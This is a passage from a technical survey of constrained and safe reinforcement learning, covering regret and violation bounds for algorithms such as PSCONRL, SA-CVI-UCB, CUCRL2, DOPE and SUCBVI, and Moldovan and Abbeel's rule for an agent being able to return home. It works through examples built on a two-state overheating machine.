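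Sometimes no policy meets the limit in the sampled model. An earlier algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues then ignores the limit and maximises reward. Provodin and colleagues use a two-state example to show why this can fail. The agent can stay in a state where every step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or try to leave for a state where both are 0. An attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.9, which the agent does not know. The limit on average cost is 0.5275, about the lowest that any policy can meet, so whenever the agent samples a probability below 0.9, the limit appears unattainable. Under the earlier algorithm, the agent then stays to collect reward and learns nothing about leaving. In simulations, this algorithm far exceeded the limit.

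Provodin and colleagues' own algorithm, PSCONRL, uses such blocks to explore. It picks the state it has visited least and takes what looks like the shortest route there. In the example, this meant trying to leave, so the agent learned the probability and its average cost stayed close to the limit. They proved that in communicating MDPs the expected regret and violation are both at most of order $D S\sqrt{A T}$, up to logarithmic factors. PSCONRL does not need to know the length of the run, the spans or the Slater margin.

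This guarantee is Bayesian, so it holds on average over the environments in the prior, but not necessarily in any particular one. It also requires a long run. If we set the theorem's unstated constant to 1, the minimum for the two-state machine is tens of millions of steps.

The prior must contain only communicating MDPs, so the agent starts out certain there are no traps. In their experiments, Provodin and colleagues used a Dirichlet prior, which gives every transition some positive probability, so the agent could never conclude that a Broken machine would stay broken forever. With three states and their settings, an agent that had watched the machine stay broken for 1,000 steps would still put its chance of recovery at about 0.0002 per step.

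On two grids where a Mars rover must limit its time on steep ground, PSCONRL had lower regret than the algorithms it was compared with and about the same constraint violation as C-UCRL. In a third test, the agent could push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out. PSCONRL found the best policy, while C-UCRL found only a safe but worse one. However, the box was never permanently stuck, because reaching the goal returned the agent to the initial state.

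### What excess cost can buy

Primal-dual algorithms are efficient, but their theory used to depend on stronger assumptions about the MDP. The usual proof of strong duality, which ensures that a correct weight on harm (the Lagrange multiplier) exists, assumes that stationary policies can achieve all the time shares in the linear program. This is true of unichain MDPs but not of all weakly communicating ones. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, from May 2026, proves strong duality without this assumption.

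The time shares that satisfy the program's balance conditions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Stationary policies can achieve every point in its interior and every corner, and miss only some points on the boundary. In the two-room example, the shape is a triangle, and the missing points lie on the side between "always stay in the first room" and "always stay in the second". The proof then has three steps:

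1. Policies can come as close as we like to any missing point, so the best value under the limit is the same as in the linear program.
2. A linear program with a solution always has a correct price.
3. Once the price is fixed and the limit removed, some corner is optimal, and a stationary policy can achieve it. The program's price is therefore also correct for stationary policies.

In a multichain MDP, there may be no policy that connects all the relevant states, so the interior points may be unattainable. It is unclear whether strong duality over stationary policies holds in this case.

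A correct price $\lambda^*$ limits how much an agent can gain by exceeding the limit. With high probability,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\;\ge\;-\lambda^*\,\mathrm{Violation}(T)-O(\sqrt T).$$

On the machine, where the price is 0.8, the always-fast agent's regret of −107 after 1,000 steps is −0.8 times its violation of 133.

Analyses of primal-dual algorithms usually bound a combination of regret and violation, and this inequality lets them bound the violation separately. Suppose that $\mathrm{Regret}+\lambda\,\mathrm{Violation}$ is at most $B$ for every $\lambda$ from 0 to $2/m$, where $m$ is the Slater margin. Setting $\lambda=0$ bounds the regret but not the violation, because a very negative regret could offset a large violation. The optimal multiplier is at most $1/m$, so each unit of violation lowers regret by at most $1/m$. With $\lambda=2/m$, that unit also adds $2/m$ to the combination,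 for a net increase of at least $1/m$, so the violation is at most about $mB$.

The paper uses this argument for *linear CMDPs*, where rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in $d$ known features of each state and action. The error bounds then depend on $d$ instead of the number of states. In 2023, Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff obtained $\sqrt T$ bounds for the same problem with an algorithm that has no known efficient implementation, and $T^{3/4}$ bounds with an efficient primal-dual one. Their efficient algorithm allows estimated values to vary between states by as much as the block length $H$. The 2026 algorithm caps the values at a fixed amount above the lowest one, which it calculates from the spans of the best policy. This reduces regret and violation to $T^{2/3}$.

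Changes in the penalty weight on harm prevent a better rate. The algorithm updates this weight once per block, and the harm in one block can exceed the limit by as much as $H$, so a single update can be large. With the best step size, these updates contribute a loss of order $\sqrt{HT}$. Shorter blocks reduce this loss but increase the loss from planning only $H$ steps ahead. The best compromise is again $H=T^{1/3}$.

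### Making the excess part of the state

In September 2026, Yu and colleagues removed the changing price. In their algorithm, SA-CVI-UCB, the agent carries a running total $z$ of its violation so far and treats it as part of the state:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+c(s_t,a_t)-\ell,\qquad z_1=0$$

The algorithm rounds $z$ to a multiple of about $1/\sqrt T$. The agent knows the costs, so it knows exactly how each action will change $z$ and only has to learn the original transitions. What it learns about running fast at one value of $z$ applies at every other value.

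The limit then enters through a modified reward:

$$\tilde r=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1})$$

The function $\Phi$ is a *Huber potential*, which is zero for negative totals, then quadratic, then linear:

$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } z\le 0\\[2pt] \Lambda z^2/(2W) & \text{if } 0<z\le W\\[2pt] \Lambda\,(z-W/2) & \text{if } z>W\end{cases}\qquad \Lambda=\frac{2}{m},\quad W=\sqrt T$$

If the machine runs for a million steps, $\Lambda$ is 10 and $W$ is 1,000. When $z$ is 50, a Hot step raises $z$ by 0.8 and reduces the modified reward by about 0.4, while a Cool step lowers $z$ by 0.2 and adds about 0.1 to the reward. When $z$ is 200, the changes in reward are four times as large. The slope of $\Phi$ thus weights harm in the modified reward according to how far the agent is over the limit.

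On the machine, the slope reaches the correct price of 0.8 at $z=80$. Running fast is worth the penalty below that point, and running slow is better above it. An agent that already knew the transitions would let its violation rise to about 80 and keep it near there for the rest of the run. That equals the excess cost of 80 Hot steps in a million steps, or 0.00008 per step.

Over the whole run, the potential terms telescope, meaning that each one cancels against the next and only the last remains:

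$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t-\Phi(z_{T+1})$$

An agent that maximises the modified reward therefore maximises its original reward minus a penalty on the final violation. This is an ordinary problem with no limit on harm, and its reward function never changes. The Huber potential keeps its slope to at most $\Lambda$. A purely quadratic potential would also telescope, but its slope would keep rising with $z$, so a single step could produce a huge reward or penalty.

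The agent then learns in blocks of $\sqrt T$ steps:

1. Starting from the last step of the block and working backwards, calculate the value of every action for every state and running total. Use the observed transition frequencies, and add a bonus that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state.
2. For each running total, cut off any state's value that exceeds the lowest one by more than $2C$. The constant $C$ depends on the Slater margin and the spans of the best policy, but not on the block length.
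3. Take the actions with the highest values, and carry both the state and the running total into the next block.

The cut-off, or clipping, keeps the estimation error from growing with the length of the block. The values of the best policy never vary by more than $2C$ at a given running total, so clipping leaves the estimates optimistic. Regret on the modified problem is of order $\sqrt T$. Planning one block at a time loses at most $C$ per block, and there are only $\sqrt T$ blocks, so

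$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)+\Phi(z_{T+1})\;\le\;O(\sqrt T)$$

apart from logarithms. Since $\Phi$ is never negative, this bounds the regret. For the violation, Yu and colleagues use the price inequality from the May paper. One unit of violation lowers regret by at most $1/m$, but once $z$ exceeds $W$, it adds $2/m$ to the potential. The left-hand side would therefore become too large if $z$ went far beyond $\sqrt T$. Regret and violation are both of order $\sqrt T$ with high probability, which no efficient algorithm had achieved for weakly communicating MDPs with a finite table of states.

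The theorem needs a known Slater margin, known spans and a run length fixed in advance. It also assumes that a best stationary policy exists, which the two-room example shows is not always true. Yu and colleagues report that they used generative AI tools to find the construction with the Huber potential and that they developed the proofs themselves.

### How useful the guarantee is in practice

"Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial, of order $S^2A\,T^{5/2}$. For the two-state machine and a million steps, that is about $8\times10^{15}$ operations, which would take three months at a billion per second. Most of the computation comes from the running total, which can take up to four billion values.

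The constants in the regret bound are also large. For the machine, with a failure probability of 5% per event, $C$ is about 170, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss even in a run of a billion steps. The theorem describes how regret and violation grow, but does not give an engineer a usable limit on either.

In their experiments, Yu and colleagues used a smaller bonus than the theorem requires. They left out the constant and logarithm and replaced $C$ with a smaller quantity that depends on the current slope of $\Phi$. On the machine, the same changes would reduce the factor in the bonus from about 2,100 to about 2.4 when $z$ is 80.

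Their test problem is a chain of eight states with two actions. In the early states, the action that earns reward also works against the constraint. They ran each algorithm ten times for 32,000 steps. SA-CVI-UCB's regret and constraint violation both grew more slowly than time and were lower than those of the primal-dual algorithm of May 2026. With Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff's efficient algorithm, violation grew in proportion to time.

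Chen and colleagues' linear program had negative regret, but its violation grew in proportion to time, by about one span per block. This is consistent with their theorem, because the blocks were seven steps long only because the run was short. In a longer run, the blocks would be longer and the allowance per step smaller.

Yu and colleagues also multiplied each algorithm's bonus by factors from 0.1 to 10, with three runs for each. SA-CVI-UCB's regret and violation still grew more slowly than linearly for every factor up to 1, while every other algorithm had linear regret or violation for at least one factor. They do not report the same slow growth for factors of 3 and 10. Even those factors are far below what the theorem would require on a problem like the machine, so the good results come from a less cautious algorithm than the one in the proof.

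The table compares the growth rates, with all constants and logarithms left out.

| Algorithm | MDPs covered | Growth of regret and violation | Size at $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-CMDP (Singh, Gupta and Shroff) | Close to ergodic | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Policy optimisation (Chen and colleagues) | Ergodic | Regret $\sqrt T$, violation constant | 1,000 (regret) |
| Linear program (Chen and colleagues) | Weakly communicating | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
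| Span-restricted search (Chen and colleagues) | Weakly communicating; no efficient method known | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| PSCONRL (Provodin and colleagues) | Communicating; average over a prior | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Efficient primal-dual (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff) | Weakly communicating, linear | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,600 |
| Primal-dual with clipping (*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*) | Weakly communicating, linear | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
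| SA-CVI-UCB (Yu and colleagues) | Weakly communicating | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |

With a limit of 0.2, the agent may incur a total cost of 200,000 in a million steps. An excess of 1,000 is 0.5% of that, 10,000 is 5%, and 31,600 is about 16%.

### Problems with too many states to list

SA-CVI-UCB needs a table of all the states, so it does not apply directly to large problems. Yu and colleagues explain that it loses its advantage in linear CMDPs because the agent there estimates future values by regression, and the error margin has to widen with the variety of value functions that the regression might have to fit. With a table, the agent instead estimates the transition probabilities, and one error margin covers every possible set of values.

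The running total adds to this variety because, if the grid for $z$ has spacing $\Delta$, one step can lead to as many as $2/\Delta$ different totals, each with its own set of regression weights. A coarser grid reduces the number of totals but causes larger rounding errors. The best compromise is a spacing of about $T^{-1/3}$, which gives regret and violation of order $T^{2/3}$, the same orders as the primal-dual algorithm's.

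A better rate is possible with resets. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (October 2026) gives an algorithm for linear CMDPs whose regret and violation over $K$ episodes both grow as $\sqrt K$. An extended version achieves this even for "hard" violation, in which an episode below the limit cannot cancel one above it. However, its episodes have a fixed length, and an agent in an unbroken run would need longer and longer planning blocks. Finding an efficient algorithm with $\sqrt T$ bounds for linear CMDPs without resets was still an open problem in September 2026, and no such algorithm appears to have been published since.

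## Can the limit hold at every stage of learning?

The √T bounds on violation cap the total excess but do not restrict when the harm happens. Whether a limit can hold from the start depends on what "hold" means, and researchers offer four guarantees, listed here from weakest to strongest.

- *Slow-growing violation*: the total cost exceeds what the limit allows by an amount that grows more slowly than the run.
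- *Zero violation by the end*: when the run ends, the total cost is no more than the limit allows.
- *A safe policy in every round*: every policy that the agent uses has an expected cost within the limit.
- *No harmful step*: the cost stays within the limit at every single step.

The two weaker promises allow a burst of harm early in learning. Suppose the limit for the machine is 0.2 and the run lasts a million steps. An agent that always runs the machine fast for the first 7,500 steps overheats it about 2,500 times, when the limit allows 1,500. If the agent then switches to the coin-tossing policy, its violation stays near 1,000, which is the square root of a million. If it instead keeps its average cost at 0.198 for the rest of the run, it overheats the machine about 1,985 fewer times than the limit allows over those steps, so it ends with no violation.

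| Promise | Fast burst, then coin-tossing | Fast burst, then slightly below the limit | Coin-tossing throughout | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing violation | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Zero violation by the end (on average) | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A safe policy in every round | Broken | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| No harmful step | Broken | Broken | Broken | Kept |

### Zero violation by the end

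An agent can end with no violation if it aims below the limit and saves enough to offset the harm it does while learning. Wei, Liu and Ying (2022), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm...*, use this idea for a single run without resets. Their algorithm, Triple-QA, is model-free, which means that it doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It estimates how much reward and how much cost follow each action in each state, which takes less memory and computation. In a run of $K$ steps, it works as follows:

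1. In each state, take the action with the highest estimated reward minus weighted cost.
2. After each step, update both estimates for that action, using a discount factor close to 1 as a substitute for the long-run average.
3. After every $K^{2/3}$ steps, compare the estimated average cost with a target of $\ell-\varepsilon$, slightly below the limit. Raise the weight on cost if the estimate is above the target and lower it otherwise. Then reset the estimates and continue from the current state.

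In a run of a million steps, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent changes the weight every 10,000 steps.

The tightening $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $K^{-1/6}$, so over $K$ steps the agent aims to stay below the limit by a total of $K\varepsilon$, which is of order $K^{5/6}$. Wei and colleagues make $\varepsilon$ large enough for this total to outweigh the excess from learning once $K$ is large. Aiming below the limit also loses reward, up to $\varepsilon/m$ per step if the Slater margin is $m$, so regret is of order $K^{5/6}$ too. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 100,000 in a million steps, compared with 1,000 for an algorithm with a √T bound.

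The guarantee covers only the expected total at the end of the run. An individual run can finish over the limit, and the violation can be large at any earlier time. The theorem assumes that every stationary policy keeps visiting every state, which rules out traps and even the original machine. The designer also has to know an upper bound on the spans.

Finally, the run has to be long enough:

$$K\;\ge\;\left(\frac{18\,\kappa\sqrt{SA\,\iota}}{m}\right)^{6}$$

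Here $\kappa$ is the largest relevant span or 1, whichever is larger, and $\iota$ is a logarithmic term. For the machine with the worse cooling system, the minimum is about $10^{23}$ steps, which would take three million years at a billion steps per second.

Wei and colleagues tested Triple-QA on a grid of 100 squares with obstacles. The algorithm quickly learned to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below the limit of 0.15. An algorithm that ignored the constraint earned more reward but exceeded the limit. These results are encouraging for Triple-QA, but no simulation could run long enough to test the theorem.

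### Never falling far behind a baseline

Conservative exploration guarantees a limit at every step of an unbroken run, but the limit is on lost reward instead of cost. Garcelon and colleagues require the learner's total reward to stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what a known baseline policy would have earned. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that conservative exploration constrains the learning algorithm, while a CMDP constrains the optimal policy. A company can therefore use the rule to protect its income during learning without restricting what the agent may eventually do.

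The rule comes from bandit problems, in which the agent faces the same choice every time, whatever it did before. For MDPs, as described earlier, Garcelon and colleagues rejected three ways of measuring the learner's total and chose a fourth, the expected rewards of the policies that the learner actually used. The rejected measures would go wrong as follows:

- *The gains of the policies used.* A policy that travels for 1,000 steps to reach a state with a reward of 1 per step has a gain of 1. This measure would credit the learner with 1,000 units before it had earned anything.
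- *The rewards received.* Suppose two identical machines always run fast. After two steps, there is a one in four chance that the first has earned 1 and the second 2, so the first has fallen behind by half through bad luck. An allowance for luck would have to grow as $\sqrt t$, so the rule would become looser as the run went on.
- *The expected rewards over all possible runs of the learner.* The learner could simulate itself in its estimated model, but the error in the simulated total would grow with time.

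Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a safety test to UCRL2. At the start of each block of steps, it does the following:

1. Find the optimistic policy, as UCRL2 does.
2. Calculate the lowest gain that this policy could have in any MDP that fits the data.
3. Add up pessimistic totals for all past blocks and for the new one.
4. If the sum is high enough, follow the optimistic policy for the block. Otherwise, follow the baseline.

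Leaving out small calculation errors, the test is:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(T_j\,\underline g_j-\mathrm{sp}(\underline h_j)\Big)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big(g_b\sum_{j=1}^{k}T_j+\mathrm{sp}(h_b)\Big)$$

Block $j$ lasts $T_j$ steps, $\underline g_j$ and $\underline h_j$ are the pessimistic gain and bias of its policy, and $\mathrm{sp}$ is the span. The baseline's gain $g_b$ and bias $h_b$ are known, assuming a company has records of its current policy. The left side subtracts a span for each block because the block may begin in a bad state. The length of a UCRL2 block is not known in advance, so CUCRL2 limits each block to at most one step longer than the previous one and tests the worst case.

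The test lets surplus reward from earlier steps offset low reward later. Suppose the baseline earns 0.4 per step and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.36 per step. After 1,000 baseline steps, it has earned 400 and needs 360. Ignoring the spans, the surplus of 40 allows $40/0.36$, or about 111, further steps with no reward.

In a bandit problem, the agent could use up the whole surplus and then rebuild it at 0.04 per step by returning to the baseline. In an MDP, the agent must also account for the state the experiment leaves it in. If the baseline would need 50 steps to recover from that state, the agent must keep 18 units in reserve and stop experimenting after 61 steps. After "overdrive", no reserve is large enough. An agent that breaks the machine at step 1,001 has earned 401 in total, so it falls below the required total at step 1,114 even if it returns to the baseline.

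CUCRL2 avoids the problem by assuming that the MDP is ergodic, so every policy eventually reaches every state. Its guarantee depends on the *worst-case diameter*, the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another. UCRL2 needs only the ordinary diameter, which uses the fastest policy between each pair of states, because an optimistic planner can always plan to leave a bad state. A pessimistic estimate for a fixed policy has to allow for that policy staying in a bad state for a long time. The machine with the worse cooling system has an ordinary diameter of 2 and a worst-case diameter of 10. The original machine has an infinite worst-case diameter, because an agent that always runs slow never gets from Cool to Hot. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether conservative exploration without resets needs the stronger assumption.

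With high probability, CUCRL2 satisfies the rule at every step and has regret of order $\sqrt T$, like UCRL2. The learner may have to follow the baseline for a number of steps that also grows as $\sqrt T$, whereas in bandit problems this number stays constant. The constants are again large. For the machine with the worse cooling system, an always-slow baseline and a 10% allowance, the bound permits about two billion baseline steps in a million-step run, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that follows the baseline throughout.

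CUCRL2 did much better in an experiment on managing a warehouse with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step, and the best policy earned 0.603. Results were averaged over 100 runs of 70,000 steps each. CUCRL2 first followed the baseline, then alternated between the baseline and optimistic policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. A larger allowance shortened the cautious phase. CUCRL2 never broke the rule, while UCRL2 broke it for a substantial share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when the allowance was small. But the experiment used newer data to re-evaluate past policies, which improves performance but invalidates the proof of the regret bound.

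### A safe policy in every episode

An agent can keep every policy within a cost limit in a single run if it knows the transitions and has a safe baseline, as Zheng and Ratliff's C-UCRL does. With resets, it can do so even when it has to learn the transitions. Resets also make conservative exploration easier, and Garcelon and colleagues found that the number of episodes that use the baseline grows only logarithmically. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the conservative constraint to each episode separately, so the learner can't offset one very bad episode with good results from earlier ones.

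Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, describe an algorithm that keeps costs within a limit in this way. The agent knows a safe baseline policy and its expected cost, but not the transitions, rewards or costs. It follows the baseline for a fixed number of episodes. Before each later episode, it solves a linear program with three adjustments for uncertainty:

- It raises the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried, which encourages exploration.
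- It may choose the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, which also encourages exploration.
- It raises the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried, which discourages policies that might be unsafe.

Favourable transitions can make a policy look less harmful than it is, so the increase in cost is large enough to cover that error. With high probability, the expected cost of every policy then stays within the limit, including those of the first episodes. Regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order

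$$\frac{S H^3\sqrt{AK}}{C-C_b},$$

where $C$ is the limit on the total cost of an episode and $C_b$ is the baseline's expected cost.

The opening phase can be long. At first, the added costs are so high that even the baseline appears to exceed the limit, and the linear program may have no solution. The agent has to repeat the baseline until its estimates are accurate enough for the baseline to pass, which takes on the order of $S^2AH^4/(C-C_b)^2$ episodes. In one experiment, a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets was allowed to use a fast connection five times on average in each ten-step episode, and the baseline used it once. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 550,000 opening episodes for this experiment.

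In the experiments, DOPE never exceeded the limit. Its regret began to level off sooner than that of OptPess-LP, an earlier safe algorithm that used the baseline for much longer. An algorithm without the added costs had lower regret on the media player but exceeded the limit. A less cautious baseline slightly reduced DOPE's regret.

DOPE limits a policy's expected cost, not the actual cost of each episode. Suppose the machine starts Cool, runs for ten steps and may be Hot for at most two of them. The coin-tossing policy has an expected cost of about 1.84, so it is safe by this definition, but the machine is still Hot for three or more steps in 24% of episodes.

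A baseline that is barely safe slows learning, because the agent can rarely risk trying anything else. According to Zuo and Stradi, earlier methods had regret of order $\sqrt T/d+1/d^2$ over $T$ episodes, where $d$ is the baseline's known margin. Their algorithm, described earlier, first finds a safer baseline, with at least half the largest possible margin $\rho$. If $d$ is 0.02 and $\rho$ is 0.2, its regret over a million episodes is about 5,250, compared with 52,500 for the earlier methods, ignoring constants and logarithms.

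By comparison, a method that starts without a safe policy and finds one by trial and error breaks the limit during the search. Its total violation is at most of order $1/\rho^4$, however many episodes follow. For $\rho=0.2$, that is 625, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that starts with a safe policy can avoid these violations.

### When only the final policy is safe

Some papers promise "zero violation" only for the policy that the agent returns after learning. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. They assume that it knows the rewards and costs and has to learn the transitions. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the returned policy may exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$. Under *strict feasibility*, it must meet the limit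 exactly. The numbers of episodes, without constants and logarithms, are:

$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the largest margin of any policy over a whole episode. The relaxed figure is also the minimum for problems with no cost limit, so when a small excess is allowed, the constraint requires almost no extra data. For ten-step episodes on the machine, with an error of 0.1 and a margin of 2, learning takes 400,000 episodes if a small excess is allowed and ten million if it is not.

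The strict version aims slightly below the limit, as Triple-QA does. At the end, the agent returns a mixture of all the policies it used, which is followed by drawing one at random for each episode. The mixture's expected cost is the average of the policies' expected costs, so it meets the limit if the total violation is zero. But this average can include harmful early policies that later, more cautious ones offset. The agent has already used those early policies during learning, and someone who follows the mixture may draw one of them again. Returning a single policy with the same expected cost would avoid only the second problem.

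### Counting every harmful step

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, do not let any step offset another. In their model, each state $s$ has a cost $c(s)$, and the violation over $T$ steps is the sum of all amounts above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(c(s_t)-\tau,\,0\big)$$

Step-wise violation differs from a signed total, in which a good episode offsets a bad one, and from a clipped total, which adds up only the episodes whose expected cost is too high. In the ten-step example, the coin-tossing policy has no positive violation under either total. With a threshold of 0.2, its step-wise violation grows by about 1.5 per episode.

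The SUCBVI algorithm starts without a safe policy and treats every state as safe. It estimates each state's cost from noisy observations and records which states have followed each action. It marks a state as unsafe when the state's cost is clearly above the threshold. Then it works backwards from the end of the episode and also marks any state in which every action may lead to a marked one. In the remaining states, it chooses only among actions that have not led to a marked state. A self-driving car could learn this way to slow down before a crash becomes unavoidable.

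SUCBVI has to overheat the machine to discover that Hot is harmful and that "fast" leads there. After that, it always runs slow. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that zero violation is impossible for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. They prove an upper bound on the violation of order $\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and show that every algorithm with low regret must have a violation of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in some MDP. States barely above the threshold are the difficult cases because they take many visits to distinguish from safe ones. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount, the violation stops growing with $T$.

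SUCBVI also depends on resets. If the designer marks Broken as a state with a high cost, the agent can try "overdrive" in one episode, see the result and avoid that action in the next. In a single run without resets, the agent learns this too late to use it. Xiong and colleagues also assume that a completely safe policy exists from the starting state, although the agent doesn't know that policy.

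### Learning only from safe behaviour

An agent can avoid harmful steps from the beginning if a safe policy collects all of its data. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, separate the policy that acts during learning from the one that the agent is learning. The acting policy, called the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, need not be very good, but it must stay within a set of safe states and vary its actions enough to provide useful data. The agent uses these data to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward that it can expect after each action. From the estimates, it derives a new policy:

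$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\;e^{\,Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

The new policy favours actions with high estimated values but stays close to the behaviour policy, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps it closer. The calculation of $Q$ also favours staying close to the behaviour policy, so that the agent does not assign high values to actions outside its data.

The tilde marks a slightly smoothed version of the behaviour policy, which gives every action a small positive probability. The smoothing does not affect data collection, but it means that the formula alone does not exclude an unsafe action from the final policy. In a table of values, an action the agent has never tried keeps its initial value of zero. Zero is low if the actions it has tried have positive values, as in the paper's experiments, but high if they all have negative values.

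Lim and colleagues either built the behaviour policy from prior knowledge of the task or learned it from recorded runs. On FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, they wrote rules that gave zero probability to every action leading into a hole. To balance a pole on a moving cart, they trained a neural network to imitate a standard feedback controller with some randomness. The recorded runs contained no unsafe states, and the agent trained on them without taking actions itself. In every case, the knowledge of what was safe came from outside the learner. A shield also needs such knowledge, but uses it to remove unsafe actions before the learner chooses.

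On FrozenLake, the learned policy succeeded more often than the behaviour policy and learned faster than standard Q-learning on the same data. It also did well on the pole-balancing task with the imitated controller, but performed poorly with continuous forces when the behaviour policy came from recorded runs. The learned policies exceeded the paper's safety limit of 9 degrees less often than the alternatives at most levels of reward, but some still exceeded it. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, their method allows a small probability of visiting unsafe states, so the strict guarantee depends on an assumption about the behaviour policy.

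On the two-state machine, a behaviour policy that never visits Hot must always run slow. Its data contain only one action in Cool, so the agent has no other action to compare it with and can't improve. Learning from safe behaviour helps only where there are several safe ways to act and someone already knows enough of them.

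## How can an agent make sure it can return from where it explores?

An agent that has no complete list of safe actions can still avoid lasting damage if it goes only where it can get back from. The safety rule of Moldovan and Abbeel, described earlier, requires the agent to be able to get home when someone recalls it at a random time $T$. To state the rule exactly, let $\beta$ be the agent's belief, a probability distribution over the transition functions $P$ that it might face. The agent follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ from its home state $s_0$ until the recall, and a return policy $\pi_r$ afterwards. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is some return policy for which

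$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big(\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0\;\big|\;P,\;\pi_o\text{ until }T,\;\pi_r\text{ afterwards}\big)\Big)\;\ge\;\delta.$$

The agent has to commit to one return policy without knowing which transition function is the true one.

### Simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions, which we can restate with the machine.

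Safety has to be a property of whole policies, because the risk of an action can depend on how often the agent takes it. A list of safe states and actions is therefore not enough. Suppose the machine has a "boost" that breaks it for good with probability 0.1 each time. An agent that boosts twice and then runs slow can still get home with probability at least 0.81, so its policy is safe at a level of 0.8. A third boost lowers the probability to 0.73, and an agent that keeps boosting will eventually break the machine.

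The definition requires a single return policy, instead of a different one for each possible environment, because a way back can exist without the agent knowing which one it is. In another version of the Heaven or Hell problem, a broken machine has two buttons, one that repairs it and one that wrecks it completely, and the agent has no idea which is which. A way back exists, but whichever button the agent plans to press, the plan works with probability 0.5.

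An agent that plans with average transition probabilities can overestimate its chance of returning. Suppose the broken machine has one restart button, which either always works or never does, with equal probability. On average a press works half the time, so the agent calculates a 0.999 probability of success within ten presses. But if the first press fails, all the others will too, so the true probability of getting home is 0.5.

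### A stricter rule that the agent can compute

The exact definition is hard to use. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. Their proof converts 3SAT, a logic problem, into the problem of getting home. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses with three conditions each, and a solution makes at least one condition in every clause true without contradicting itself. To get home, the agent must pass through one of three states for each clause, and it can leave a state only if the matching condition is true. The agent has a chance of getting home only if the 3SAT problem has a solution.

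They therefore use a stricter constraint that is much easier to compute. The agent does plan with the average transition function $\bar P$, but pays a penalty wherever it is uncertain:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big(\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big)$$

The penalty is zero where the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative everywhere else. For any total reward between 0 and 1, such as the probability of getting home, a policy's value in the average model with this penalty is never higher than its value under the belief. A policy that passes the stricter test is therefore δ-safe.

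For the restart button, the probability that a press works is either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. It falls 0.5 short of the average in half of the cases, which contributes −0.25. The probability that the machine stays broken contributes the same amount, so $\sigma=-0.5$. The corrected probability $v$ of getting home then satisfies $v=-0.5+0.5+0.5\,v$, which gives $v=0$. The true probability is 0.5, and the average model without the penalty gives 1 for an agent that keeps pressing. If the button works with probability 0.8, the corrected probability is 0.6. In both cases the corrected chance of failure is twice the true one, and Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their experiments.

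The agent then solves two problems:

1. *Find the return policy.* The agent earns 1 when it reaches home, where the run ends, and $\sigma$ for every step on the way. The best value from a state $s$, written $v(s)$, is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from there.
2. *Find the exploration policy.* The agent maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, under the average model and subject to

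$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\,v(s_t)+\gamma\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)\;\ge\;\delta.$$

The return policy affects the exploration problem only through $v$, so the agent can solve the return problem first and then the exploration problem, each with a linear program. The exploration problem is a CMDP, and its best policy may choose some actions at random. In practice this sometimes produced aimless random walks, so the agent instead takes the safest of the actions the policy proposes. It then updates its belief and plans again.

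All of these probabilities come from the agent's belief, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. The belief must also let the agent learn about a state before visiting it, for example by linking it to other states. An agent that can learn about "overdrive" only by trying it will never discover that it is safe.

### Exploring grids and craters

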